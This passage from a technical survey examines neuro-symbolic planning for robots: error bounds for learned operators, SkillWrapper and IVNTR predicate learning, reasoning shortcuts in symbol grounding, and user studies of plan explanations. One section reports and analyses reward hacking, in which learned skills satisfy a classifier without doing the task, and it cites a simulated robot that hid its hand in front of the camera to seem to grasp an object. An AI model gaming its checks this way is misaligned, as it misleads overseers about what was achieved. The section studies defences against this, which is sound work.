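Both terms grow with the length of the plan, but with γ = 0.99, planning errors are multiplied by 100 and the controller's execution errors by 10,000. The bound is too loose to predict performance. Seven operators with an execution error of 0.01 each give a limit of 700, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step can collect at most 100 in total discounted reward. The bound allows more loss from the controller, but it does not prove that the controller causes more of the loss.

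Their second bound is tighter. If operator i has an average error μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and no error differs from its average by more than M, then with probability at least 1 − p the total error is at most

Σμᵢ + √(2 Σσᵢ² ln(1/p)) + (M/3) ln(1/p).

Suppose each of seven skills takes 1 second too long on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second and a maximum deviation of 3 seconds from the average. With 95 per cent confidence, the whole plan takes at most 7 + 6.5 + 3.0 = 16.5 seconds too long. The proof uses an inequality for independent errors, but the theorem doesn't list independence among its assumptions. If a bad stop at the door slows both UnlockDoor and OpenDoor, their errors aren't independent and the bound may not hold.

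Baheri and Alm tested the two-level system in two small grid worlds where moves sometimes fail and leave the agent in place. With one key and one door, a network without a planner also did fairly well but took more steps. With several keys, doors and items, the network alone almost never finished, and the two-level system succeeded only some of the time. The logic of keys and doors was correct because the researchers had defined both the world and the operators. They attribute the two-level system's failures to controller errors that accumulate over long plans.

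Operators that a robot learns for itself add errors of their own. In the simulated block-moving tasks of *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, one symbolic state can cover arrangements in which the same action has different results. The simplest version of the planner keeps only the most common result. A second version samples from all the results that the robot has observed, and so considers more plans. The researchers created each goal by applying between one and five random actions to a starting arrangement:

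| Actions used to create the goal | Most common result only (% solved) | All observed results (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 72 |
| 2 | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 34 | 44 |
| 4 | 28 | 36 |
| 5 | 22 | 29 |

If failures were independent, a 62 per cent success rate for one action would fall to about 9 per cent for five. The actual decline is slower, probably because some problems are easy at every step and others are hard from the start. The failures also include problems for which the planner had no suitable operator.

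The researchers then added a check before execution. A second network predicts where each block will end up, and a plan passes if the predicted final positions are close enough to the goal. Of the plans that passed, 94.2 per cent succeeded, and of those that didn't pass, 90.9 per cent failed. The check greatly improves reliability, but it depends on a network that nobody can interpret. A person with only the symbolic plan could not have told which plans would succeed.

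### How SkillWrapper learns its operators

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses similar theory to decide when a robot's vocabulary is too small. The robot starts with working skills but no predicates or operators. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model, here GPT-5) suggests sequences of skills to try. The system prioritises sequences that it predicts will include both successes and failures, and pairs of skills that it has rarely run in succession. It records an image before and after each attempt, and whether the skill succeeded.

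They define three properties that a set of operators can have:

- It is correct if, for every skill, the preconditions hold in exactly those states from which the skill succeeds, and the predicted results match exactly those states that count as success.
- It is sound if, in every plan it allows, each skill succeeds and leads to the predicted symbolic state.
- It is complete if it allows a plan for every task that some sequence of the skills can solve.

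Soundness lets a reader trust a plan, and completeness lets them trust the answer "no plan exists". For example, a certifier checking that the robot can't open the door without the key would rely on completeness.

The system asks the foundation model for a new predicate in two situations. In the first, a skill has succeeded once and failed once, but the current operators predict success both times. OpenDoor would trigger this rule after one attempt from 2 centimetres and another from 6, and the model would have to propose a predicate that separates the two images, such as "the gripper is within reach of the handle". In the second situation, a success and a failure produce the same change in the symbolic state. This happens with skills that no later skill depends on. For example, until the robot has a predicate for peanut butter on bread, spreading it successfully looks the same as failing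 to. The system scores each proposed predicate against all the recorded attempts and keeps only those that score high enough.

To learn operators, it groups the successful attempts at a skill by the change they produced. The preconditions are whatever was true at the start of every attempt in the group. Conditions that were true only by coincidence therefore stay in until a counterexample removes them. One robot with two arms learned this precondition for spreading peanut butter with a knife, shortened here:

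```
Spread
  needs: the knife is coated, the knife is in the right gripper,
         the jar is in the left gripper
```

Spreading does not require holding the jar. The robot had to hold it to scoop, and none of its six skills could put it down, so it was still holding the jar every time it spread. The operator fits everything this robot can do, but someone who used it to find out why the robot keeps holding the jar would wrongly conclude that spreading requires it. If engineers later added a skill for putting the jar down, the planner would not allow spreading after that skill was used.

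### What the guarantees assume

Yang and colleagues prove that any correct model their system learns is also sound and complete. Their definition of soundness excludes plans that reach a state where two operators for the same skill both apply and predict different results. The system learned such operators on a real arm. One operator for picking up an object requires only an empty gripper. Another also requires the object to be on a plate, and includes the effect that the plate becomes free. The first operator applies whenever the second does, and a planner using the first in those cases would predict that the object is in the gripper and still on the plate.

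Another theorem is that once the system has resolved every conflict of the two kinds, its operators agree with every attempt recorded so far. This holds even if the foundation model misjudges images, but it gives no assurance about states the robot hasn't tried.

A third theorem, which does apply beyond the collected data, shows that the average error of the robot's operators tends to zero as the robot collects more episodes. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the robot observes the full state, that the set of possible models is finite, and that the foundation model labels every predicate correctly. It also assumes that the learned model fits all the data, whereas the actual system discards small groups of attempts as noise. The average is over the situations the robot encounters while exploring, so an error in a rare situation barely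 affects it.

The theorem gives no practical estimate of how many episodes are enough. The number it requires grows with the number of possible operators per skill, which Yang and colleagues bound at 3^(P·|O|^μ), where P is the number of predicates, |O| the number of objects and μ the largest number of slots in a predicate. With nine predicates, six objects and two slots, as in one of their kitchen models, the bound is more than 10¹⁵⁴.

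The door example shows why the assumption about repeatable results matters. After inventing the predicate "within reach of the handle", the system would find that GoToDoor only sometimes makes it true. It would therefore learn two operators for GoToDoor, one with that effect and one without, probably with the same preconditions. To open the door, a planner would choose the operator with the effect. The new plan would appear to account for reach, but it would still fail one time in three.

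A proof that covers every state also needs a formal description of the lower level. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) uses the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, to describe both levels. A mapping translates each high-level action into a low-level program, so that "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature". The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if the two levels match step by step under this mapping. In that case, if the high-level theory implies that a plan will reach a goal, the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out the plan will reach it. This method is hard to apply to a learned controller because nobody has a set of logical axioms that describes what the network will do.

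### How well the learned operators worked

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with 20 easy problems (solvable in at most 7 steps), 20 hard ones (at most 15 steps) and 10 impossible ones. A system recognised an impossible problem if it returned no plan. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Source of the operators | Easy solved (%) | Hard solved (%) | Impossible recognised (%) |
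|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned with the simulator's own predicates | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| Learned from randomly chosen skills | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Learned with predicates invented in batches | 23 | 2 | 63 |
| No operators (a foundation model picks each action) | 46 | 14 | 20 |

The third row shows that learned operators can be wrong even when the symbols are accurate. This baseline received the correct truth value of every predicate, and its eight predicates were enough to tell any two states of the kitchen apart. But none of them directly expressed that an item has nothing on top of it, which is a precondition for picking it up. The learned operators left this condition out, so the planner proposed pulling items from the bottom of a stack. It produced plans for more than half of the problems that were impossible to solve.

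A perfect score on impossible problems isn't enough either. With the operators learned from randomly chosen skills, the planner correctly found no plan for every impossible problem, but only because it could solve almost nothing. If a certifier used this planner to check whether the robot could open the door without the key, "no plan exists" wouldn't be evidence of safety. SkillWrapper also solved many of the possible problems, so its score on the impossible ones means more.

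Even so, it failed on 60 per cent of the hard ones. One cause was an unnecessary predicate for whether an object was on the cutting board, which split the recorded attempts into groups too small to rule out coincidental preconditions. A vocabulary can therefore be too large as well as too small. Misread images were another common cause.

The number of attempts also suggests that most of SkillWrapper's failures came from lasting errors in the model or its reading of the scene rather than bad luck. Systems could try several plans per problem, apparently up to ten, since the one that solved no hard problems averaged exactly ten. SkillWrapper averaged 2.7 attempts on easy problems and 6.3 on hard ones. If each unsolved problem used all ten attempts, those problems alone account for 2.6 and 6.0 of these averages, so SkillWrapper must have solved most of the others on the first or second attempt.

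On a real tabletop arm, SkillWrapper recognised impossible tasks in only 10 of 15 trials (66.7 per cent), from three runs of five tasks. In the other five, a reader would have seen a plan for something the robot couldn't do. The expert's operators did worse, at 46.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a foundation model judges predicates more reliably when it has worded them itself. The overlap described above between the expert's operators for picking things up may also have contributed. Predicates invented in batches scored highest, at 86.7 per cent, but the resulting operators had so many needless preconditions that they ruled out most possible tasks too. With so few trials, the ranking is uncertain, but the perfect result in simulation didn't carry over to the real arm.

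### Reading a printed operator

Without any testing, someone who reads an operator can say what the planner will assume. They can work out which skills it will consider in a given symbolic state, why it placed one step before another, and what it will record after a skill unless the classifiers report something else. These conclusions hold even if the operator is wrong, because the planner uses it either way. Conclusions about the robot need evidence from running the skills:

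| What the reader sees | How it can mislead | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A listed precondition | it may be a coincidence, like the jar in the left gripper | run the skill with only that condition false |
| No mention of some condition | the skill may still need it, like the 4 cm limit | run the skill from many states that satisfy the printed preconditions |
| A listed effect | it may be only the most common result | count how often it holds when the skill stops |
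| No mention of some fact in the effects | the planner treats the fact as unchanged | compare the scene before and after, including things that have no predicate |
| A complete plan | its steps may share a cause of failure | run the whole plan, not just each skill |
| "No plan exists" | the operators may omit something the robot can do | look for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal anyway |

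The choice of starting states matters as much as the number of runs. A test of OpenDoor has to start from wherever GoToDoor actually stops. If an engineer instead places the gripper neatly in front of the handle before each test, OpenDoor could succeed a hundred times in a row and still fail when it runs after GoToDoor.

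## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

Suppose engineers have tested all the door robot's operators and found that they predict correctly. The propositions could still have the wrong names. To see why, swap the names HasKey and DoorUnlocked everywhere they occur:

| Step | Needs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| PickUpKey | AtHook | adds DoorUnlocked |
| UnlockDoor | AtDoor, DoorUnlocked | adds HasKey |
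| OpenDoor | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorClosed | removes DoorClosed |

This is absurd to read, since picking up a key now seems to unlock a door across the room. But the planner finds the same five steps as before. Let r be any renaming that never gives two propositions the same name. Then

r((s − effect⁻) ∪ effect⁺) = (r(s) − r(effect⁻)) ∪ r(effect⁺),

so it makes no difference whether someone renames a state before or after applying an operator. Preconditions hold in the renamed state exactly when they held in the original, and the same plans reach the goal. If each classifier stays attached to its proposition under the new name, the robot also moves in exactly the same way. Success in planning is therefore no evidence that a name is apt.

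Drew McDermott, who later co-wrote the PDDL manual, raised this worry in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that programmers gave procedures names like UNDERSTAND and then credited the program with understanding. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested using a label like G0034 instead, to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the procedure understood anything.

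McDermott was writing about hand-coded procedures. When a network learns what a symbol stands for, it can learn the wrong meaning even if people chose sensible names and wrote correct rules.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

For example, a network might look at a handwritten digit and output which digit it is. A fixed rule then labels that output as even or odd. During training, the network gets feedback only on whether the final label was right.

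A network that reads every even digit as 4 and every odd digit as 7 will never make a mistake on this task. Each of the ten digits can be read as any of the five digits with the same parity, so 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways of reading them produce perfect labels, and only one of these is correct. If the network has to read different digits differently, 5! × 5! = 14,400 ways remain. More training images don't help, because the labels "even" and "odd" don't distinguish between digits of the same parity.

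This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, set out the general condition. Let f be the network's way of turning an input x into symbols, f* the correct way, and β the rule that turns symbols into a label. A network that learns from labels alone does as well as possible whenever

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every input x.

If β gives two different sets of symbols the same label, f can differ from f* and still meet this condition, even with unlimited data and no errors in the labels.

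Shortcuts can also come from too little data. Suppose a network has to add pairs of digit images and sees only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could misread the first as 3 + 6 and the second as 1 + 4 and still get both sums right. More data would help here. If another example showed two 4s with the label 8, a network that reads both images the same way would have to read each as 4.

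Marconato and colleagues' main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two symbols identically, so a network that confuses them still stops and goes at the right times. Now suppose that someone puts the same network into an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

| Scene | Symbol the network outputs | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
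|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty road | pedestrian | stops, correctly | stops needlessly |
| Pedestrian, no red light | red light | stops, correctly | drives on |
| Both | both | stops, correctly | stops, correctly |
| Neither | neither | goes, correctly | goes, correctly |

The car's behaviour doesn't reveal the problem, but its explanations are wrong, since they attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a red light. If a certifier formally proved that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, the proof would actually show that it stops for red lights. Marconato and colleagues note that a shortcut does no harm if people only need the final labels. It does matter if they want to read the symbols or use them in another task.

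### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study how to check in advance whether a task allows a shortcut. They list every match between a network's outputs and concepts that satisfies the rules. The task has no shortcuts if the intended match is the only one on the list.

In the paper's smallest example, four outputs n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃ should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Eight one-to-one matches between outputs and digits satisfy both rules. Labeling n₁ as 1 means n₂ must be 2, which leaves two matches because n₀ and n₃ can still be swapped. (The paper gives four, but the other two would use a digit twice.) Labeling n₀ as well leaves only one match.

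For larger tasks, the researchers proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single wrong match proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to check. Showing that there is no shortcut requires ruling out every wrong match, and no known algorithm can do this in polynomial time for all tasks. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them is NP-hard. Checking only whether two concepts can trade places can miss shortcuts, because three or more may be able to rotate even when no two can swap.

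These are worst-case results, and many practical tasks may be easier. Takemura and colleagues also provide a program that does the check, and they tried it on eight benchmark domains. The program needs the rules in explicit form, and their theory mostly assumes that each output matches exactly one concept.

Labelling the concepts themselves is a more direct remedy, and a few labels can be enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used one labelled example per concept. This raised a standard system's concept score from 4 to 96 per cent on a digit task called MNIST-EvenOdd, and from 25 to 94 per cent on a second synthetic task. The score is the F1 measure, which penalises both false alarms and misses, averaged over the concepts.

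Their network turns each image into a point z, and the labelled example of concept k gives a reference point c_k, called a prototype. The probability that an image shows concept k is proportional to

exp(−‖z − c_k‖²),

so it falls quickly with distance from the prototype. In an ordinary network, the pressure to satisfy the rules can push an unlabelled image towards any concept that gives the right label. With prototypes, the push also depends on which examples the image resembles. The improvement therefore comes from the labels and the prototypes together.

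The method works best when images of the same concept cluster together. Images of digits plausibly do, but a photograph of a gripper holding a key can look almost the same as one of a gripper hovering in front of the key. One labelled example of HasKey might not be enough to tell them apart.

### From classifying images to controlling a robot

All these results come from classification, where a network turns an image into symbols and a fixed rule turns the symbols into a label. They carry over to a robot or game-playing agent if three things hold:

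- The agent learns its symbols from success at the task, with no labels for the symbols themselves.
- Different readings of the symbols can lead to equally good behaviour.
- The network is flexible enough to learn the wrong reading.

SDRL doesn't meet the first condition because its researchers wrote the classifier by hand. In control, unlike in classification, a robot's symbols have to fit the states before and after each skill, which rules out some wrong interpretations. But the robot also collects its own data, so a wrong symbol can keep it away from the situations that would expose the error.

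Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, studied agents that learn the meaning of spatial words while playing Atari games. One of their rules amounts to this:

```
go right ← the player is left of the ladder
```

A small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between the two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1 for "left of". Shindo and colleagues write that nothing in the learning process prevents the agent from swapping "left" and "right". But with this rule, training on reward should discourage a complete swap, because "go right" always moves the player to the right, and an agent with the two words swapped would walk away from the ladder. The car could confuse its symbols without losing reward because both led to the same action.

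A subtler change of meaning is harder to prevent. Training on reward makes "left of" true wherever moving right earns reward, which may not be what a person means by left. In the skiing game, the region that counts as "left of" extends diagonally above each flag, because a skier has to steer before reaching it. In Kangaroo, it forms bands along the platforms, because being left of a ladder only matters on the same floor. These meanings suit the games, but someone who reads only the rule would not know about them.

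To keep the meanings close to ordinary language, GRAIL has a language model write a short program for each word, giving its usual meaning. Training then minimises

L_task + c · (1 − γt/T) · L_align,

where L_align measures how far the learned meaning differs from the program's over a grid of positions, c sets the strength of the pull, and t/T is the share of training completed. If γ = 1, the pull fades to nothing by the end, so the final meaning depends on reward alone.

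In simplified games without enemies, the agents scored at least as well as agents with hand-written concepts. But Shindo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which pulling the words strongly towards their usual meanings can lower the reward, while pulling them weakly can leave them meaningless. Using only the usual meanings led to worse performance because they were too generic.

### Names chosen by people

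Hand-written symbols can have misleading names too. A human expert wrote a predicate called obj_free for the simulated kitchen in which Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper, and defined it as an object having "nothing on top". But the expert's operators make obj_free false when the robot picks up an object and true again when the robot puts it down. A classifier that followed the definition would therefore contradict the planner's state every time the robot picked something up, for example by labeling a held tomato as free because nothing is on top of it.

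The operators work if obj_free means "available to pick up", which is how the expert used it. SkillWrapper invented a similar predicate, top_surface_clear, which stays true while the robot holds the object and so matches its definition better than the expert's predicate does.

### Predicates called P1_1 and P2_1

Other systems invent predicates without using words. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes one called IVNTR, which learns from demonstrations. People supply the robot's actions, the predicates that define the goal, and those that never change during a task, and IVNTR invents the other predicates.

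For each new predicate, it starts with a guess called an effect vector, which has one number per action:

- 1 if the action makes the predicate true
- −1 if the action makes it false
- 0 if the action leaves it unchanged

It then trains a network to find a feature of the scene that changes this way. Suppose the robot always looks at an object (Gaze) just before grasping it (Grasp), and the guess is that both actions make the predicate true. In the scene between the two actions, the predicate would have to be true because Gaze has just finished and false because Grasp is about to start. No network can learn this, so the error stays high and IVNTR tries another guess. From the predicates with low error, it selects a set that makes planning efficient.

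The results have names like P1_1 and P2_1, and a reader can interpret them only through the operators. In one task, a four-legged robot with an arm has to fetch an object from a high place and drop it into a container. It may need to move a platform and climb onto it first. These are three of the invented predicates:

| Predicate | What changes it | Some actions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| P1_1(robot) | Grasp makes it false | Grasp, Pick (lift a platform), MoveToPlace |
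| P2_1(robot, target) | MoveToGaze and WalkOn make it true | Gaze, Grasp, Drop |
| P2_2(robot, target) | Gaze makes it true | Grasp, Drop |

P2_1 probably means that the robot is standing where it can look at the target, and P2_2 that its hand camera can see the target. P1_1 fits "the robot has not grasped a target" better than "the hand is empty". Grasping an object makes it false, but picking up a platform doesn't, and P1_1 must still be true for the robot to carry the platform to a new place. A reader who took P1_1 to mean "the hand is empty" would be wrong whenever the robot was carrying a platform.

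In another domain, satellites take readings of targets. Moving a satellite to a target makes P3_0 false, and every instrument requires it to be false, so P3_0 means that the satellite is *not* pointing at the target. P2_0 and P2_1 record that a satellite has sprayed a target with chemical X or chemical Y, respectively. The camera requires P2_0, and the infrared sensor requires P2_1. Readers can tell these two predicates apart only because people named the actions. If the actions and the remaining predicates had anonymous names too, swapping X with Y and the camera with the infrared sensor would leave the operators looking the same. The car's rule about pedestrians and red lights is ambiguous in the same way.

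### Does readability cost performance?

Li and colleagues compared IVNTR's effect vectors with "ground-truth" ones. On new block-stacking tasks with more blocks than in training, the system succeeded in 82.0 per cent of cases with its own vectors and 62.8 per cent with the ground-truth ones. They take this as a sign that a search can find better abstractions than human engineers.

It would be easy to conclude that readable symbols hurt performance, but the comparison doesn't test this. The ground-truth vectors come from a planner that the researchers built by hand, and they contain only the pattern of which actions switch each predicate on or off. In both versions, a network still had to learn what the predicate looks like in a scene. The hand-built planner, with its own predicates, gives a better idea of how well human symbols can work:

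| System | Blocks, familiar sizes (%) | Blocks, new sizes (%) | Climbing and measuring, familiar (%) | Climbing and measuring, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built planner | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Learned from ground-truth vectors | 80.0 | 62.8 | 90.4 | 61.2 |
| IVNTR | 100.0 | 82.0 | 91.6 | 65.6 |

The hand-built planner did better than IVNTR on new tasks in all six simulated domains. This comparison isn't a clean test of readability either, because experts also built the rest of that planner and IVNTR was trained on its solutions. On a real robot, the gap was small, at 83 against 78 per cent for one task and 59 against 55 for the other.

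These results don't show that a readable vocabulary lowers performance, because the ground-truth vectors may have been harder for a network to learn from. GRAIL gives better evidence of a performance loss, since its agents did worse when they had to use the ordinary meaning of "left" in a game where a different meaning was more useful. An engineer could instead keep the learned meaning and make it readable with a more accurate name, such as "should steer right for the next flag".

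### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

SkillWrapper's foundation model gives each predicate a name and a one-sentence definition. The system checks whether a predicate is true by prompting the model with an image and that definition.

The renaming argument still applies to the planner, which works with any names, but not to the classifier. If someone replaced "holding" and its definition with Q7, the model would have no description to compare with the image. So when a robot with such a classifier plans successfully, that is some evidence that the names fit. However, the model's answers might also reflect what is usual in a kitchen rather than what the image shows.

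Because the model generates its predicates as it goes, there were no existing labels to check the classifiers against, so Yang and colleagues compared their outputs with the images by hand. They counted a predicate as correct in an image only if the model was right about every object the predicate could apply to. Average accuracy was 86.7 per cent for a single-armed robot and 98.5 per cent for a two-armed one.

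The predicates behind the first average varied widely in accuracy. Four of the single-armed robot's six predicates were right every time, while "gripper_empty" and "holding" were right only 60 per cent of the time and caused all of that robot's planning failures. The researchers traced the errors to one sponge, which was probably too close in colour to the background. All six of the robot's operators have at least one of these two predicates in their preconditions, so a mistake about the sponge could block or wrongly allow any of them. The two predicates were nearly always wrong together, so neither could be used to check the other.

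For the two-armed robot, the weakest predicate was "Coated", which should be true when there is peanut butter on the knife. It was right 88.3 per cent of the time and caused most of the planning failures. In one image, the model classified a clean knife as coated, probably because of the lighting.

Camera position also affected how well the predicates matched their names. In a separate test with the single-armed robot, all six predicates were right every time from a nearby viewpoint. From further away, accuracy fell to 80 per cent for "holding" and "gripper_empty" and to 90 per cent for "mug_full". These figures are rough because the test used only five arrangements per viewpoint.

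The model also produces near-duplicate symbols, which SkillWrapper doesn't remove. The two-armed robot has both "LidOff" and "Closed" for its jar, and its operator for opening the jar requires "Closed" to be true and "LidOff" to be false. An error in either one stops the robot from opening the jar. But duplicates can also reveal errors, because the classifier has clearly made a mistake if it marks both as true.

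### Skills that learn to pass their own test

The robots in SkillWrapper already had working skills, so classifier errors affected only planning. In SDRL and similar systems, the classifier also determines when a skill receives a bonus, so the skill may learn to trigger the classifier without achieving what the symbol's name describes.

Suppose the door robot judges HasKey from a camera image, and the test is true whenever the key and the gripper overlap in the picture. In 1,000 recorded images, the test is wrong in only five, where the gripper happens to be in front of the key without holding it. That is 99.5 per cent accuracy. The robot then practises PickUpKey and can earn the bonus in two ways:

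| What the robot does | Time steps | Chance that the test is passed | Discounted reward (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the key | 60 | 70% | 0.7 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.38 |
| Holds its gripper in front of the key | 20 | 100% | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 |

Learning by reward favours the second, because it can train the robot to reach states that the classifier gets wrong. After training, the robot may end every attempt in a state that made up only 0.5 per cent of the original images, and HasKey will then be wrong every time, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

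In this example, UnlockDoor would keep failing, which would probably expose the problem. But if the skill comes last in the plan, no later skill depends on it. A robot could learn to make a slice of bread look spread, and the planner would record the goal as reached.

OpenAI described a real case of this kind in 2017. A simulated robot was learning to grasp an object, with rewards based on people's judgements of short video clips. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People and a reward model trained on their answers judged the grasp, rather than a planner's classifier, but the error has the same cause.

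Choosing between possible movements can have a similar effect without further learning. IVNTR proposes random movements and uses its invented predicates to reject the ones that would fail. Removing these checks cut success on new satellite tasks from 93.2 to 16.8 per cent, and on a task of measuring people's temperatures from 88.4 to 1.4 per cent. But if only one proposed movement in 100 is good, and the predicate accepts it along with 2 per cent of the bad ones, about two out of three accepted movements are bad. Li and colleagues' pictures of accepted positions include some false positives.

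### Keeping symbols tied to their names

The simplest protection against a skill that passes its test without doing the task is a second test that is not used in training. For HasKey, the robot could lift its gripper and check whether the key moves with it. NS-VLA's gripper rule is a simple test of this kind. The second test also has to fail in different situations from the first. Two tests that use cameras on the same side of the table could both count a hovering gripper as a grasp.

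Engineers can also measure the classifier's accuracy again after training, using the states in which the skill stops. In the key example, checking a handful of these states would reveal the problem, while the original 1,000 images would not. They have to repeat the check each time they retrain the skill, because the new controller may satisfy the classifier in a new way.

Fixing a reasoning shortcut requires information that separates the confused symbols. Training the car on the ambulance's task as well would provide this, because the correct action in an emergency is different for a pedestrian and a red light. Labels also work if they cover the easily confused cases. For HasKey, ten labelled pictures of a hovering gripper would help more than a hundred of an empty hook. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found effective methods that avoid the cost of labelling.

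GRAIL needs no labels from people, but a language model can write a program for "left of" only because the relation depends on two positions. A program that recognises peanut butter on a knife would be much harder to write.

If no more information is available, engineers can still find out which symbols are uncertain. Marconato and colleagues review one method, which is to train several networks on the same task and compare their symbols. If ten networks all label digits correctly as even or odd, some might read the same 4 as a 0, others as a 2 or an 8. Their disagreement would show that the task doesn't determine the symbol. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all ten may have learned the same easy shortcut.

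McDermott's suggestion also works as a test for learned symbols. Engineers can hide a predicate's name, show people scenes where its classifier is true and scenes where it is false, and ask them what the difference is. If people looking at HasKey answer "the gripper is near the key", the name is wrong. Some scenes need to come from the trained skill's attempts, because in ordinary recordings a gripper that covers the key is usually holding it.

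## Do people understand and predict these systems better?

Even if every symbol has an accurate name and every operator describes its skill correctly, a person who watches the door robot with its plan on a screen may do no better than one who watches the robot alone. Only experiments with people can settle this, and those experiments have measured different things: which explanation people prefer, whether they learn how the task works (such as that a locked door needs a key), whether they can predict the robot's next step, and whether they notice that something has gone wrong. Someone who does well on one measure can do badly on another; for example, a person who knows that the door needs a key may still not notice that the gripper is empty.

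Few experiments test this with people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, of which only 16 included a user study. The SDRL and NEXUS papers don't include one either. One reason is that user studies are expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes replacing them with measurements of how long a policy takes to run and how much memory it uses. These measure how simple a policy is for a computer to run, which may not match how simple it is for a person to read.

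### Explanations that name a condition

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations from their search algorithm on 100 graduate students. The first experiment asked 40 of them which of two explanations they preferred for why an alternative was worse than the agent's plan. One explanation named a missing precondition, or a concept that made a step costly. The other was shorter and gave only the step that failed and where it failed, or the cost of each step.

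For failed steps, 19 of 20 students preferred the explanation that named the precondition. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the one that named the concept. If students had chosen at random, majorities at least this large for these explanations would occur about once in 50,000 tries for preconditions and once in 170 for costs. But the students were only moderately satisfied with the completeness of the explanations they chose, rating it on average 3.47 out of 5 for failed steps and 3.21 for costs, on a scale starting at 1.

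In the second experiment, students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. They had three minutes, and the fastest could earn a bonus. Whenever a player tried a move whose precondition wasn't met, the game showed an explanation and restarted. One group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that matter most to an AI agent.

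| Explanation | People | Average time (seconds) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The saliency group took about 50% more steps but three times as long, so they probably spent much of the extra time working out what the highlighting meant. The highlighted area included the switch, but highlighting doesn't show that the switch has to be on, while the other explanation reveals that rule. There was no group without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the saliency maps helped at all.

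The researchers also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those students didn't report having looked at the explanation. If one kind of explanation was easier to ignore, this could have made the groups less comparable. The puzzle was small, and the algorithm's classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate on these games. A robot with a camera may not reach that accuracy. More importantly, the students played the game themselves and learned one of its rules faster, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict what a learned controller would do.

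### Predicting what the agent will do

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing people on a two-level robot. The robot opens medicine bottles, some with safety caps that need a push or a pinch. Its symbolic planner, learned from 64 human demonstrations, contains the likely sequences of steps. A neural network also suggests the next step from the forces on the gripper, and the robot combines the two.

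The researchers divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. Four groups also received an explanation: a live display of the planner's steps, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a written summary at the end. People then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new run without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

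| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Next action predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1 |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1 |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1 |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4 |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3 |

Seeing the planner's steps raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The gain lasted after the display was gone, so people had learned something about the order of the steps. Showing the forces as well made almost no difference, and showing the forces alone didn't reliably improve either measure.

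People with the written summary predicted the robot significantly better than people with no explanation, but didn't trust it more. The display of the planner's steps raised trust by ten points, although every group had seen the robot succeed once and fail once. Edmonds and colleagues treat greater trust as a benefit, but they didn't test whether the higher ratings were closer to the robot's real success rate. The display that people found most reassuring also left out the network, even though the network alone opened the bottle with the pinch cap more often than the planner alone.

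This robot also differs from SDRL and similar systems in that, according to Edmonds and colleagues, engineers designed its basic motions by hand and the neural network only helped choose between them. If the skills were learned, people could read the next step from a visible plan, but they would have more trouble predicting whether that step would work.

A plan can also help people infer a robot's goal, depending on which part they hear first. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants heard a simulated warehouse robot's plan one piece at a time in each of 12 scenarios and guessed which of three goals it had. The paper's method puts the most informative steps first. To guess as well as they did with that order, people needed almost the whole plan when the robot started from the beginning, and about half when it started from the end. The door robot's first step, going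 to the hook, fits many goals, while "open the door" nearly identifies the goal.

Knowing only the next action may be of little use. Towers and colleagues trained neural agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

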